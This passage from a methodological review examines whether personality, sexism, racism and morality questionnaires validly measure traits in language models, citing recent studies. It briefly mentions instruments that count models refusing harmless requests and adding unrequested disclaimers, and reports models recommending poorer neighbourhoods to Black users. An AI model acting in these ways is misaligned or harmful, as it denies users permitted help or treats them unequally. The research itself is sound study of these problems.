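Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measured the effect by changing the instructions instead. They had nine models play 50 fictional characters with known Big Five profiles. Each character answered once honestly and once so as to make the best possible impression. For each trait, the size of the effect was

d = average change in score / standard deviation of the changes,

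with the sign reversed for neuroticism, so that a positive number always meant a more desirable score. If the average change is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.5, d is 1.6. The effect was consistently large when the models rated one statement at a time.

Okada and colleagues then arranged 60 statements in pairs, so that the two statements in each pair were about equally desirable but concerned different traits. The model had to indicate which statement described the character better, and by how much. For example, "I finish what I start" might appear with "I am kind to strangers". Neither is clearly more flattering, so a model can't improve its whole profile by picking the nicer statement. To match the statements, they had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how desirable each one was from 1 to 9. The ratings within a pair never differed by more than 0.18 points.

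The paired format substantially reduced the effect and largely preserved the intended profiles, though the trade-off between the two varied by model. It requires a more complicated scoring method, because each choice gives a point to one trait instead of another, so counting the choices would give every respondent the same total.

This is good evidence that the format makes deliberate faking harder. It is weaker evidence of how much a model flatters itself when it isn't told to. If its "honest" answers are already too favourable, the change between the two conditions will understate the problem. The characters' answers could also be checked against known profiles, but no one has such a profile for the model itself.

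### Three wordings of every item

Researchers have tried to make items suit models better. According to Ye and colleagues, some teams have turned statements about oneself into requests for advice, which are closer to how people use chatbots. Others have written new statements about values that matter for AI.

Plisiecki and colleagues used the models' answers to decide what the questionnaire should measure. Their earlier analysis of 50 models had found one dominant dimension, how far a model presents itself as having experiences, which they named the Pinocchio Axis. They then divided this dimension into two scales. Scale A covers distress, loss of control, personal flaws and socially risky opinions. Scale B covers happiness, warmth, absorption in stories, inner speech and a sense of meaning.

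They built the scales from a pool of 1,308 human items. A pool item had to correlate at roughly 0.45 to 0.50 or more with its intended dimension and below 0.30 with the other, ignoring the sign. They also dropped pool items that presupposed a body, a job or a life history, and wrote extra reverse-keyed items where the pool had too few. Each of the 48 scored items had three versions.

| Version | Scale A | Scale B |
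|---|---|---|
| Original | "Unable to relax" | "It doesn't take much to evoke a happy response in me" |
| Paraphrase | "I find it hard to relax" | "Even little things can make me happy" |
| New item on the same theme | "My body often stays wound up even when nothing is wrong" | "I often catch myself smiling for no particular reason" |

The new items were written from a definition of the theme, without access to the original wording. The 41 models answered all three versions, with each item in a separate conversation. Scores on the same scale correlated at 0.84 on average between versions, compared with 0.27 between different scales. The models therefore ranked in much the same order even when every sentence was changed.

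To assemble the final questionnaire, the researchers gave each version of each item a score:

C = average of three correlations − 0.25 × |correlation with the other scale| − refusal rate

The three correlations were with the rest of the items in the same version, with the same scale in the other two versions, and with the original dimension. Suppose these are 0.70, 0.60 and 0.80 for an original item, which also has a correlation of 0.20 with the other scale and a refusal rate of 0.03. Its C is 0.70 − 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.62. The version with the highest C was selected, unless a paraphrase came within 0.05 of it. The paraphrase was then preferred, because all the paraphrases used the same seven-point scale. A paraphrase with a C of 0.60 would be selected over this original.

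The assembled questionnaire had 29 paraphrases, 12 originals and 7 new items. Some versions of an item can score well by chance, so the researchers repeated the whole selection 100 times, each time using 21 randomly chosen models and testing the result on the other 20. The assembled questionnaire had alphas of 0.92 for scale A and 0.90 for scale B, but a questionnaire using only the original wordings did about as well, at 0.93 and 0.88. The mixture was more convenient to administer but not clearly a better measure.

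Response bias could make the three versions agree more closely. In every version, only four of the 24 items on each scale are reverse-keyed, so 1 − 2 × 4/24, or two thirds, of any bias stays in the score. Bias can't explain all of the agreement, however, because it would also raise the correlation between scales A and B. If it affects both scales equally and they are otherwise unrelated, it accounts for about 0.27/0.84, or a third, of what the versions have in common. In a later sample of 183 open models, the correlation between the scales fell from 0.36 to 0.03 after an adjustment for acquiescence.

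Despite the screen, the final questionnaire includes "My heart pounds or races" and an item about disorganisation at work. These items make little sense as literal self-descriptions, but they may still show how readily a model speaks as if it were a person. When the researchers replaced the language of experience in scale B items with phrases such as "I process", the items stopped varying with the rest of the scale. Rewording an item to apply more literally to a model can therefore remove what the scale measures.

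Agreement with scale B also seems to depend heavily on training. Post-training raised the score in 62 of 67 comparisons with the corresponding base model, by 0.20 on average. Part of this rise may come from the format, because the base models could only output a number from the scale. Still, agreement with "Even little things can make me happy" appears to reflect the character that developers have given a model more than any happiness.

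### Borrowed tests or new ones

Human questionnaires come with human norms, decades of research and familiar trait names. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren’t Human*, reject the idea that models' scores measure personality, but accept that the tests might provide a standard vocabulary for how chatbots interact with users. They list six features of human personality, including stability over time and relevance to behaviour, and conclude that models fully satisfy none of them. Some of these features are only unproven in models; the paper describes the evidence on stability over time, for instance, as limited and inconclusive.

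Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should stop using human tests on AI and develop new ones. They compare the practice to attaching a heart rate monitor to a robot arm, where a reading of zero wouldn't mean the robot had died. In their view, a questionnaire is calibrated for a particular population, and its scores lose their meaning outside that population unless researchers validate it again.

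The condition that a borrowed test has to meet is called measurement invariance. Respondents with the same level of a trait must have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. Sühr and colleagues write the answer to item i as

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here ξ is the trait, αᵢ is the item's starting level, λᵢ is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, and εᵢ is noise. Suppose that for "I like to go to parties" people have α = 0.4 and λ = 0.9, while models have α = 1.0 and λ = 0.1. A person with a sociability of 4 gives an average answer of 4.0, and an equally sociable model gives 1.4. The model looks withdrawn because the item's α and λ differ between people and models.

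If invariance fails between people and models, it is harder to justify using human norms, which are one of the main reasons to borrow a test. Models might still be comparable with each other, since the item might work the same way for all of them, but researchers would have to check that separately. Scores close to human averages are poor evidence of invariance. In one reference sample, people's average Big Five scores were between 2.89 and 3.66 on a five-point scale, so a model that always chose the middle option would come close on several traits.

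New tests can use items that researchers can check, such as those in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* about refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested disclaimers. These items make more sense for a model than items about parties, and the scales are highly reliable, but the scores barely correlate with raters' judgements of the models' behaviour. Adapting items to models does not necessarily make the answers more stable, either. Researchers can, however, detect wrong answers to the new items. If a model answers that it does not add needless disclaimers, for example, they can count the needless disclaimers in its replies.

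## Convergent validity: do two questionnaires on the same trait agree?

Researchers can't count extraversion the way they can count a model's disclaimers. Psychologists have the same problem with people, and one way they address it is to measure a trait twice, by different means, and see whether the results agree. Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same construct, and discriminant validity is the absence of strong agreement between measures of different constructs. A new extraversion questionnaire should rank respondents much as an established one does, but not as a conscientiousness test does.

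Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that a new test needs evidence of both convergent and discriminant validity. A test score depends on both the trait and the method used to measure it. Method variance is the variation in scores that comes from the method. Two tests may therefore agree because they measure the same trait or because they share a method.

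One of their examples was a study of 57 people's attitudes towards authority. In interviews, attitudes to father and boss correlated at 0.64, which looks like evidence of a general attitude to authority. The same people also described both men on a checklist of traits. The interview and checklist measures of attitude to the father correlated at 0.40, but those of attitude to the boss correlated at −0.10. Attitude to father in the interview correlated at only 0.19 with attitude to boss on the checklist, so much of the 0.64 had apparently come from using the interview for both attitudes.

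### A table of traits and methods

Campbell and Fiske's remedy was to measure several traits by several methods and put every correlation in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. A small invented version has two traits, extraversion and conscientiousness, and two questionnaires, Q1 and Q2. Suppose the traits are unrelated and every score has a variance of 1, made up of four independent parts:

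score = trait + shared method + own method + noise

The shared method is anything that raises or lowers a respondent's scores on all four scales, such as a tendency to agree when most items are forward-keyed. A questionnaire's own method is anything that affects only its two scales, as unusual answer labels might. The correlation between two scores is then the sum of the variances of the parts they share.

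If the variance is 0.70 for the trait, 0.05 for each method part and 0.20 for the noise, the trait explains nearly all the agreement. The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, meaning the correlation of each scale with a repeat of itself.

| Agreement from the trait | Extraversion, Q1 | Conscientiousness, Q1 | Extraversion, Q2 | Conscientiousness, Q2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion, Q1 | (0.80) | | | |
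| Conscientiousness, Q1 | 0.10 | (0.80) | | |
| Extraversion, Q2 | 0.75 | 0.05 | (0.80) | |
| Conscientiousness, Q2 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.10 | (0.80) |

Now suppose the trait has a variance of only 0.10 and the shared method 0.65, with the other parts unchanged.

| Agreement from the shared method | Extraversion, Q1 | Conscientiousness, Q1 | Extraversion, Q2 | Conscientiousness, Q2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
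| Extraversion, Q1 | (0.80) | | | |
| Conscientiousness, Q1 | 0.70 | (0.80) | | |
| Extraversion, Q2 | 0.75 | 0.65 | (0.80) | |
| Conscientiousness, Q2 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.70 | (0.80) |

The two extraversion scales correlate at 0.75 in both tables, so a researcher needs the correlations between different traits to tell the two situations apart.

Campbell and Fiske proposed four checks:

1. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate well above zero.
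2. Those correlations should be higher than the ones between different traits measured by different methods.
3. They should also be higher than the ones between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits should be related to one another in the same pattern whichever methods the researcher uses.

Both tables pass the first three checks, because 0.75 is higher than 0.70 and 0.65, so the size of the gap matters as well as its direction. Across questionnaires, same-trait correlations exceed different-trait correlations by 0.70 when the agreement comes from the trait and by 0.10 when it comes from the shared method. In this example, the gap equals the trait's share of the variance.

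Campbell and Fiske also looked for method variance by comparing the correlations between different traits within one method with those across methods. In both invented tables, the within-method correlations are higher by 0.05. This comparison detects effects specific to one questionnaire but misses the 0.65 that the two questionnaires share. A high correlation between different traits may also arise because the traits are related, rather than from the method.

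Measurement error further complicates the comparison. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, a recent extension of the framework, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) object that raw correlations mix this error with real relationships. With reliabilities of 0.80, even two scales that measured exactly the same thing would correlate at only √(0.80 × 0.80) = 0.80. The classical correction divides the observed correlation by this ceiling, so 0.75 becomes 0.94. Marsh and colleagues instead fit a statistical model to the individual items. Both corrections remove only measurement error, so they would also make agreement that comes from a shared method look stronger.

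### Two questionnaires are nearly one method

Campbell and Fiske described reliability and validity as parts of one continuum, running from agreement between very similar ways of measuring a trait (reliability) to agreement between very different ways (validity). Two questionnaires that both use agreement scales are therefore close to the reliability end, even when people answer them.

Two questionnaires on the same trait are even more alike for a language model than for a person. Items in both are short statements followed by a numbered or lettered scale, so a bias toward one end of the scale raises or lowers both scores. The items also overlap in meaning. One Big Five questionnaire uses "I am the life of the party" and another uses "is talkative", and a model that has learned how people use these phrases will tend to treat them alike. A model that recognises one questionnaire as a personality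 test will probably recognise the other too.

High agreement between two such questionnaires is therefore weak evidence that either measures a trait, much like agreement between alternate forms of one test. Low agreement is more informative, because if two questionnaires this similar rank the same respondents differently, either at least one of them does not measure the trait it is named for or the scores are mostly noise. The same reasoning applies to correlations between related traits that should rise together, such as sexism and racism.

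### Two Big Five questionnaires and 1,250 profiles

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues tested convergent validity with the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the 44-item Big Five Inventory in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023). A revised version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. The study covered 18 models.

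Serapio-García and colleagues put short biographies in the prompt, with sentences such as "I like to remodel homes", to get a sample of respondents from each model. They combined 50 biographies with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer scale, for 50 × 5 × 5 = 1,250 profiles. They presented each item in its own prompt and took the option with the highest probability as the answer.

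They counted an average same-trait correlation of at least 0.60 as strong. For discriminant validity, it also had to exceed the correlations between different traits by at least 0.40 on average. The table shows 11 of the 18 models. The different-trait correlations are absolute values. Because of rounding, the gaps differ slightly from what you get by subtracting the correlations shown.

| Model | Average gap | Same trait | Different traits |
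|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B (base) | −0.24 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 70B (base) | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
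| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.39 |

All the base models failed, with same-trait correlations between −0.01 and 0.05. GPT-3.5 Turbo also failed. Its two questionnaires correlated at 0.84 on the same trait, but its scores for supposedly different traits correlated at 0.55, so the gap fell short of 0.40. Without the different-trait column, this failure would not be visible. Two of the passes are fragile, because elsewhere the paper gives gaps just below the threshold, 0.39 for Llama 2-Chat 70B and 0.38 for GPT-4o mini.

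The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the 1,250 profiles contain only 50 biographies, each repeated 25 times with different surrounding text. Each profile also kept the same biography, introduction and answer format on both questionnaires. If an answer format makes a model agree more, profiles with that format score higher on both questionnaires, which raises the correlation.

This effect could be large. Suppose differences between biographies contribute a variance of 0.20 to each score, differences between formats 0.50 and noise 0.10. If both of a biography's scores come from the same format, the two questionnaires correlate at 0.70/0.80 = 0.88. If the scores come from unrelated formats, the correlation is 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. Serapio-García and colleagues could make this comparison with their existing data.

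A general tendency to agree can't fully explain these results, though, because it would also raise the correlations between different traits. For GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, same-trait correlations were about 0.5 higher than different-trait correlations. This is good evidence that these models answered according to the trait being measured, and did so consistently across the two questionnaires. But the models were playing characters described in prompts, and the consistency belongs to those characters. An actor who plays 50 roles well could produce the same correlations, and they would reveal little about the actor's own personality.

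Serapio-García and colleagues looked for further support in 11 scales of related attributes. For example, Flan-PaLM 540B's conscientiousness scores correlated at 0.74 with its scores for valuing achievement. This fits the human pattern, but the model also answered those scales as the same characters, so the comparison again relied on self-report.

### A survey about shopping

Some researchers use "convergent validity" in a narrower sense. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, reported that GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and LLaMA-3 passed a test of convergent validity and LLaMA-2 failed. They gave the models a single survey about Amazon's product recommendations rather than comparing two questionnaires. The survey had 13 items, with five on usefulness, four on ease of use and four on the intention to keep buying from Amazon.

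The correlations were between each item and the construct it belonged to within that survey. These correlations are called loadings, and Li and colleagues required each one to exceed 0.50. They also required the average squared loading on each construct, which is the share of the items' variance that the construct accounts for, to exceed 0.50. LLaMA-2's loadings on the four purchase items were 0.68, 0.66, 0.56 and 0.48. The last is too low, and so is the average of the squares:

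(0.68² + 0.66² + 0.56² + 0.48²)/4 = 0.36

This procedure tests whether items on the same scale agree with each other, which is closer to internal consistency than to agreement between separate measures. A test of convergent validity would need a second measure of perceived usefulness.

Even this narrower result is hard to interpret because of how Li and colleagues created their respondents. They ran each model 500 times. Changing the temperature or the random seed had produced little variety, so they began each run by picking a random question and filling in a random answer from 1 to 7. The model then answered the other questions in random order, with all the earlier answers in its prompt.

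If the planted answer to "I will definitely purchase products again from Amazon" is 2, a model that continues the text consistently will give low answers to the other purchase items, and if it is 7, high ones. Across 500 runs the items will correlate strongly, even if the model has no leaning about Amazon. The high loadings therefore show that a model can identify which statements belong together and keep its answers to them consistent, which LLaMA-2 may have been worse at.

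Li and colleagues also surveyed 248 people and concluded that the models' answers matched the human pattern, because usefulness and ease of use both positively predicted purchase intentions in every group. However, ease of use had the larger coefficient in people (0.65, against 0.22 for usefulness), while usefulness had the larger coefficient in all four models (in GPT-4o, 0.46 against 0.30 for ease of use). This difference counts against the match under Campbell and Fiske's fourth check, which concerns the pattern of relationships.

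### Who are the respondents?

Correlating two questionnaires requires scores from many respondents. As with Cronbach's alpha, the respondents can be different models, characters played by one model, or repeated runs of one model, and the same coefficient means something different in each case.

| Respondents | What differs between them | What a high correlation between two extraversion questionnaires means |
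|---|---|---|
| Different models | Training, size and response bias | Models that score high on one score high on the other |
| Characters played by one model | The description in the prompt | The model plays each character consistently |
| Repeated runs of one model | Random sampling, or a planted answer | Chance variation in one score carries over to the other |

The result can depend on whether the correlation is computed across models or across runs of one model. Suppose model A averages 4.0 on both questionnaires and model B averages 2.0 on both. The questionnaires agree perfectly across the two models. But across 100 runs of model A alone, with the questionnaires given in separate conversations, the scores vary only through independent sampling noise. The correlation is then close to zero, as alpha was in the same situation. This low correlation doesn't show a failure of convergent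 validity, since both questionnaires give model A the same average.

If the aim is to compare models, the respondents should be different models, but there are rarely enough of them. With eight models, an observed correlation of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.01 to 0.94. With 50 models, the interval is 0.52 to 0.82. Even these intervals are too narrow if several models come from the same family, because those models share training data and methods, so they aren't independent.

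### Looking for the five factors

Factor analysis applies the logic of convergent and discriminant validity to individual items. It is used to look for a small number of underlying dimensions, or factors, that could produce the correlations between the items. If two items have loadings of 0.7 and 0.6 on one factor and share nothing else, they should correlate at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. When people answer a Big Five questionnaire, the items should fall into five groups, one for each trait.

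Sühr and colleagues looked for these groups in the answers of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 to the 60-item BFI-2, a later version of the Big Five Inventory. Without assigned characters, the answers to most items varied too little between runs to analyse. With 100 assigned characters, the answers varied, but no model's items fell into the five groups. When Sühr and colleagues also planted the first answer, as Li and colleagues later did, Llama 2's items formed two groups.

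Cronbach's alpha did not reveal this problem. It averaged between 0.85 and 0.94 for Llama 2 and GPT-4 with characters, depending on whether the model's context included its earlier answers. Sühr and colleagues argue that such values can't be taken as evidence of reliability when the items don't follow the structure the calculation assumes.

Their statistical tests of fit are weaker evidence than the missing groups. GPT-4 scored at most 0.58 for the five-factor structure on an index where 0.95 is the usual minimum. But people scored only 0.71 on a comparable questionnaire, so applying the cutoff strictly would mean rejecting the Big Five in humans too.

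The groups may also be missing because the characters' personalities didn't vary enough. Five factors can appear only if the respondents differ along five dimensions. The characters had descriptions such as "I am a vegan. I practice yoga daily," and fifty or a hundred sketches of jobs and hobbies may not differ enough in, say, neuroticism. Serapio-García and colleagues declined to rely on factor analysis partly because repeated biographies don't provide the random individual differences it needs. When they did try it, more than 72% of the IPIP-NEO items followed their intended factor in GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, compared with less than 45% in Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. Some models therefore reproduce much of the human structure when they play characters.

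Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, instead ran each of three GPT models repeatedly, with a random temperature between 0 and 1 for each run. They collected 401 responses per model and compared them with responses from 365 people. One prompt contained both the 60-item HEXACO personality questionnaire and a 42-item questionnaire on "dark" traits such as sadistic cruelty.

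The human HEXACO answers formed sensible groups, with some exceptions. On several items, GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer in every run, which made factor analysis impossible. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the groups were mostly arbitrary, and the main factor in each consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items. A response bias produces this pattern because it shifts all the reverse-scored answers together, whatever trait they concern. Fixing the temperature did not produce a sensible structure either.

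Peereboom and colleagues also correlated the honesty-humility scale with the four dark traits. People who call themselves honest and modest should score low on the dark traits, so a negative correlation here is evidence of validity.

| Correlation of honesty-humility with | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful psychopathy | −0.57 | 0.41 | −0.24 | −0.02 |
| Grandiose entitlement | −0.50 | 0.41 | −0.22 | −0.13 |
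| Sadistic cruelty | −0.33 | 0.40 | −0.22 | no variation |
| Entitlement rage | −0.37 | 0.41 | −0.23 | −0.11 |

In this table, GPT-3.5 has the wrong sign throughout, while GPT-4 has the right one. Peereboom and colleagues nonetheless reject the conclusion that the questionnaires work for GPT-4, because its items had no sensible underlying structure.

Mixing temperatures is a second reason to doubt the GPT-4 correlations. A higher temperature tends to make the average answer less extreme, as the extraversion example with five options showed. If GPT-4's usual answers are high on honesty and low on cruelty, a run at a higher temperature will score lower on honesty and higher on cruelty. Combining runs at different temperatures could therefore produce a negative correlation between the two scores even if no underlying trait links them. Calculating the correlations separately at each temperature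 would test this.

The study by Peereboom and colleagues is much stronger evidence that repeated runs can't stand in for a human sample than it is for their conclusion that the traits may not exist in language models at all. As they partly acknowledge, their results don't establish that conclusion, because a factor analysis needs respondents who differ in the trait. If the runs are more like one person answering 401 times on the same afternoon, the analysis wouldn't find the Big Five even in a human. They reply that honesty and the dark traits should still be negatively correlated in that case, but patterns between people need not hold within one person. For example, people who type faster often make fewer mistakes, but any one typist makes more mistakes when speeding up.

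### One dimension behind 45 questionnaires

In their main analysis, Plisiecki and colleagues treated 50 models as the respondents, rather than characters or repeated runs. Their 45 questionnaires covered personality, emotion, values, thinking styles and well-being. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, then used principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis, to find the weighted combination of the 45 scores that varied most between models.

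This first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance between models, the second for 12.0% and the third for 6.8%. Each of the 45 scores had a variance of 1, so the first component carried as much variance as 21 questionnaires. If the scores had been unrelated, the first component would have accounted for roughly 8% by chance in a sample of 50.

Ignoring sign, 32 of the 45 scores correlated above 0.50 with the component, and the median correlation was 0.728. The figure was 0.946 for a questionnaire on empathy, 0.938 for one on mindfulness and 0.930 for one on difficulties in controlling emotions. Two scores that follow a third this closely must also follow each other. If their correlations with the component are a and b, the correlation between them is at least

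ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

For empathy and mindfulness, this is 0.887 − 0.112, or about 0.77.

A correlation of 0.77 between two mindfulness questionnaires would normally be strong evidence of convergent validity. In this sample, however, a mindfulness score and an empathy score correlate at least as strongly, which is a serious problem for discriminant validity. Agreement between two questionnaires is therefore weak evidence of which construct they share.

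Plisiecki and colleagues' scoring method may exaggerate the overlap between questionnaires. They weighted each item by how closely it followed the main pattern in the models' answers, rather than using the published scoring, so the HEXACO's six traits, for example, became a single score. If one response tendency is the strongest influence on every questionnaire, each of these scores will mainly reflect that tendency. The usual trait scores may overlap less. But the scoring method doesn't fully explain the overlap, since four of the Big Five dimensions were also nearly indistinguishable in the 244 models that Zierahn and colleagues tested.

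This component is the Pinocchio Axis, which Plisiecki and colleagues interpret partly as a readiness to claim experiences. In one test of that interpretation, they asked the models to answer as a typical human would. This made the models' answers to some items more alike, which suggests the models had differed mainly in what they would say about themselves. A score built from those items correlated at 0.864 with the component.

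In another test, three psychology students rated items without seeing the models' answers. Items about inner life tended to rise with the component, while socially desirable items tended to fall. Together, six such ratings explained only 22.1% of the variation in how items related to the component, so the interpretation is incomplete. Response bias probably accounts for part of the rest, since the component is closely related to acquiescence.

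The component, a general readiness to claim experiences, is method variance when measuring empathy but the trait of interest when studying how chatbots present themselves. Campbell and Fiske made the same point about response biases in people, and Marsh and colleagues recommend analysing traits and methods symmetrically for this reason.

A researcher who still wants to know whether two mindfulness questionnaires share anything specific could estimate the common component from other questionnaires and remove it. The partial correlation does this:

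partial r = (r − ab)/√((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Here r is the correlation between the two questionnaires. Suppose each correlates at 0.90 with the component. If they correlate at 0.82 with each other, the partial correlation is (0.82 − 0.81)/0.19 = 0.05, and almost all their agreement comes from the component. If they correlate at 0.90 with each other, the partial correlation is 0.47, and they share something beyond the component. The adjustment can also remove too much, because it removes any part of mindfulness that truly belongs to the component.

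## Do questionnaire answers agree with behaviour and internal signals?

Two mindfulness questionnaires may agree only because both are questionnaires. A model's behaviour, such as the letters it writes or the advice it gives, doesn't involve an agreement scale, so a habit of agreeing can't raise both the questionnaire score and the behavioural measure. By Campbell and Fiske's reasoning, agreement between such different measures is stronger evidence that both measure the trait. In the earlier invented tables, two extraversion questionnaires correlated at 0.75 whether the trait had a variance of 0.70 or 0.10. A behavioural measure with the same trait variance, but nothing else in common with the questionnaires, would correlate with them at 0.70 if their agreement came mostly from the trait and at 0.10 if it came mostly from the shared method.

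Ecological validity is agreement between questionnaire scores and behaviour in realistic tasks. *Established Psychometric vs. Ecologically Valid Questionnaires* (Choi, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the term for how closely the questions resemble the situations in which models answer users. An item about parties doesn't resemble a user's request, but it could still predict how chatty a model is.

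### Sexism, racism and morality in 17 models

Jung and colleagues checked reliability, convergent validity and ecological validity on the same 17 models, in a study published at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026. They used the 22-item sexism questionnaire, the eight-item Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale and the 30-item Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The racism scale includes statements such as "Over the past few years, blacks have gotten less than they deserve". The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures how much a respondent values care, fairness, loyalty to the group, authority and purity.

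For the alternate forms, GPT-5 rephrased every item and two researchers corrected the results. The team also recruited 150 Americans to answer both versions, and kept 144 after excluding those who failed an attention check. Averaged over the 17 models, the share of answers that stayed the same after each change was:

| Change | Sexism | Morality | Racism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased items | 57% | 63% | 62% |
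| Answer options in reverse order | 65% | 58% | 62% |
| "Your answer?" instead of "Your answer:" | 92% | 88% | 89% |

When questions were reworded, most models kept about as many of their answers as people did, although a few fell outside the human range on the racism test. That range is wide because it excludes only statistical outliers. For example, if the middle half of people kept between 50% and 70% of their answers, the range would run from 20% to 100%. People also answered both versions in one session, so some may have remembered their earlier answers.

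Some models changed most of their answers when the options were reversed. Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19% of its answers on the sexism test and Llama 3.1 8B kept 27%, while Qwen 2.5 14B kept 91%. On the racism test, Gemma 3 1B kept none, as would happen if a model always picked the first option listed. But on average, reversing the options changed no more answers than rephrasing did. Reversal looks worse because Jung and colleagues compared it with a stricter standard. They expected models to keep nearly all their answers because reversal has little effect on people.

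Some answers changed because of random sampling, since the models ran at their default temperatures. The punctuation change should affect answers least, and 8–12% of answers changed with it, so sampling alone changed at most roughly that share on average.

The tests also correlated with one another in the expected directions. The intervals here are approximate.

| Pair of scores | Expected correlation | Observed | 95% interval |
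|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism and racism | Moderate, positive | 0.47 | −0.01 to 0.78 |
| Authority and benevolent sexism | Weak to moderate, positive | 0.43 | −0.06 to 0.75 |
| Fairness and hostile sexism | Weak, negative | −0.37 | −0.72 to 0.13 |

These results, from only 17 models, are too weak to support Jung and colleagues' conclusion that the relationships between the constructs hold in language models. Every interval includes zero, and if the signs were random and independent, all three would be correct one time in eight. The estimates also changed somewhat from an earlier version of the study, which gave 0.53, 0.43 and −0.28.

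Even a precisely estimated correlation would have other explanations. The authority scale has no reverse-keyed items and the benevolent sexism scale has only three out of eleven, so a tendency to agree with statements would raise both scores. That tendency can't explain the negative correlation between fairness and hostile sexism, because it would make that correlation more positive. Post-training could explain all three correlations. A model that has learned to reject prejudiced statements and endorse fairness will do so on every questionnaire, whether or not it treats people fairly.

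### Letters, housing and advice

To find out, Jung and colleagues gave the models three kinds of ordinary request. They excluded one of the 17 models, Centaur, because it didn't follow the instructions well enough.

| Construct | Task | Behaviour score |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Write reference letters for Kelly and Joseph, with matching ages and occupations | How far the choice of words follows gender stereotypes |
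| Racism | Recommend neighbourhoods in ten US cities to white and Black users | How much better off the neighbourhoods for white users are |
| Morality | Give advice on 227 everyday dilemmas | How often the advice upholds the moral value in question |

The questionnaire scores did not predict the behaviour. For sexism and racism, the correlations were negative, so models with lower scores tended to behave in more sexist or racist ways. For the moral values, the correlations were negative or weakly positive. In people, by contrast, higher scores on the sexism questionnaire go with harsher judgements of female job applicants.

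The small sample limits this result too. With 16 models, an observed correlation of zero has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.50 to 0.50, so a weak correlation doesn't rule out a useful relationship. Discouraging correlations therefore need the same caution as the encouraging ones between questionnaires.

Jung and colleagues suggest that direct statements such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger caution learned in training, while a request for a reference letter does not. The questionnaire's fixed answer options may also distort the scores. But the behavioural tasks could equally be at fault, since they also need evidence of validity.

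The reference letters are the weakest of the three. The researchers counted words in five categories, three stereotypically male (such as "talent" and "leader") and two stereotypically female (such as "warm" and "hardworking"). For each category they calculated the odds of a category word in each set of letters:

odds = category words / all other words

They divided the men's odds by the women's for the male categories and the women's odds by the men's for the female categories, then averaged the five ratios. A score of 1 means no stereotyping on average. The models scored between 1.42 and 1.75.

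However, the published list for one of the female categories includes "her" and "him" but not "his". English uses "her" for both "I admire her" and "her work", so a letter about Kelly will contain more listed words than an otherwise identical letter about Joseph. Suppose both letters have 1,000 words, including 15 other words from this category. If Kelly's letter has 30 uses of "her", and Joseph's has 25 of "his" and 5 of "him", the counts are 45 and 20. The ratio is then

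(45/955) / (20/980) = 2.31.

With a ratio of 1 in the other four categories, the overall score is 1.26, even though the letters differ only in their pronouns. A model that uses more pronouns could therefore look more sexist than one that repeats the candidate's name.

Random variation is a smaller problem. Repeated runs of one model typically vary by 0.08, almost as much as the standard deviation of 0.09 across the 16 models' scores. But each score is an average of five runs, so sampling accounts for only about 17% of the variance between models. Differences in writing style are a more plausible problem because they recur in every run.

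The housing task is more convincing. The researchers rated each neighbourhood by adding up seven standardised census measures, including income, rent and unemployment. For each model, they subtracted the average rating of the neighbourhoods recommended to Black users from the average for those recommended to white users. The gap ranged from 0.01 for Gemma 3 1B to 3.21 for Qwen 2.5 72B, an average of nearly half a standard deviation per measure.

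This gap may come from assumptions that the racism questionnaire doesn't cover. For example, a model could assume that Black users want to live in mostly Black neighbourhoods, which are often poorer, without agreeing that Black people should try harder. A small gap may also reflect a lack of information about the neighbourhoods. Whatever the cause, the unequal recommendations could harm users, and a low questionnaire score would not reveal them.

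The moral dilemmas sometimes have little in common with the questionnaire. One purity dilemma is about whether to confront a friend who refuses to shower, while a purity item on the questionnaire says that chastity is an important virtue. A mismatch between the two scores could therefore mean that they measure different things, even though both are labelled "purity". GPT-4o judged whether each piece of advice supported the relevant value, and its judgements matched human ones in 88% of a sample of 100.

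### A questionnaire written for models

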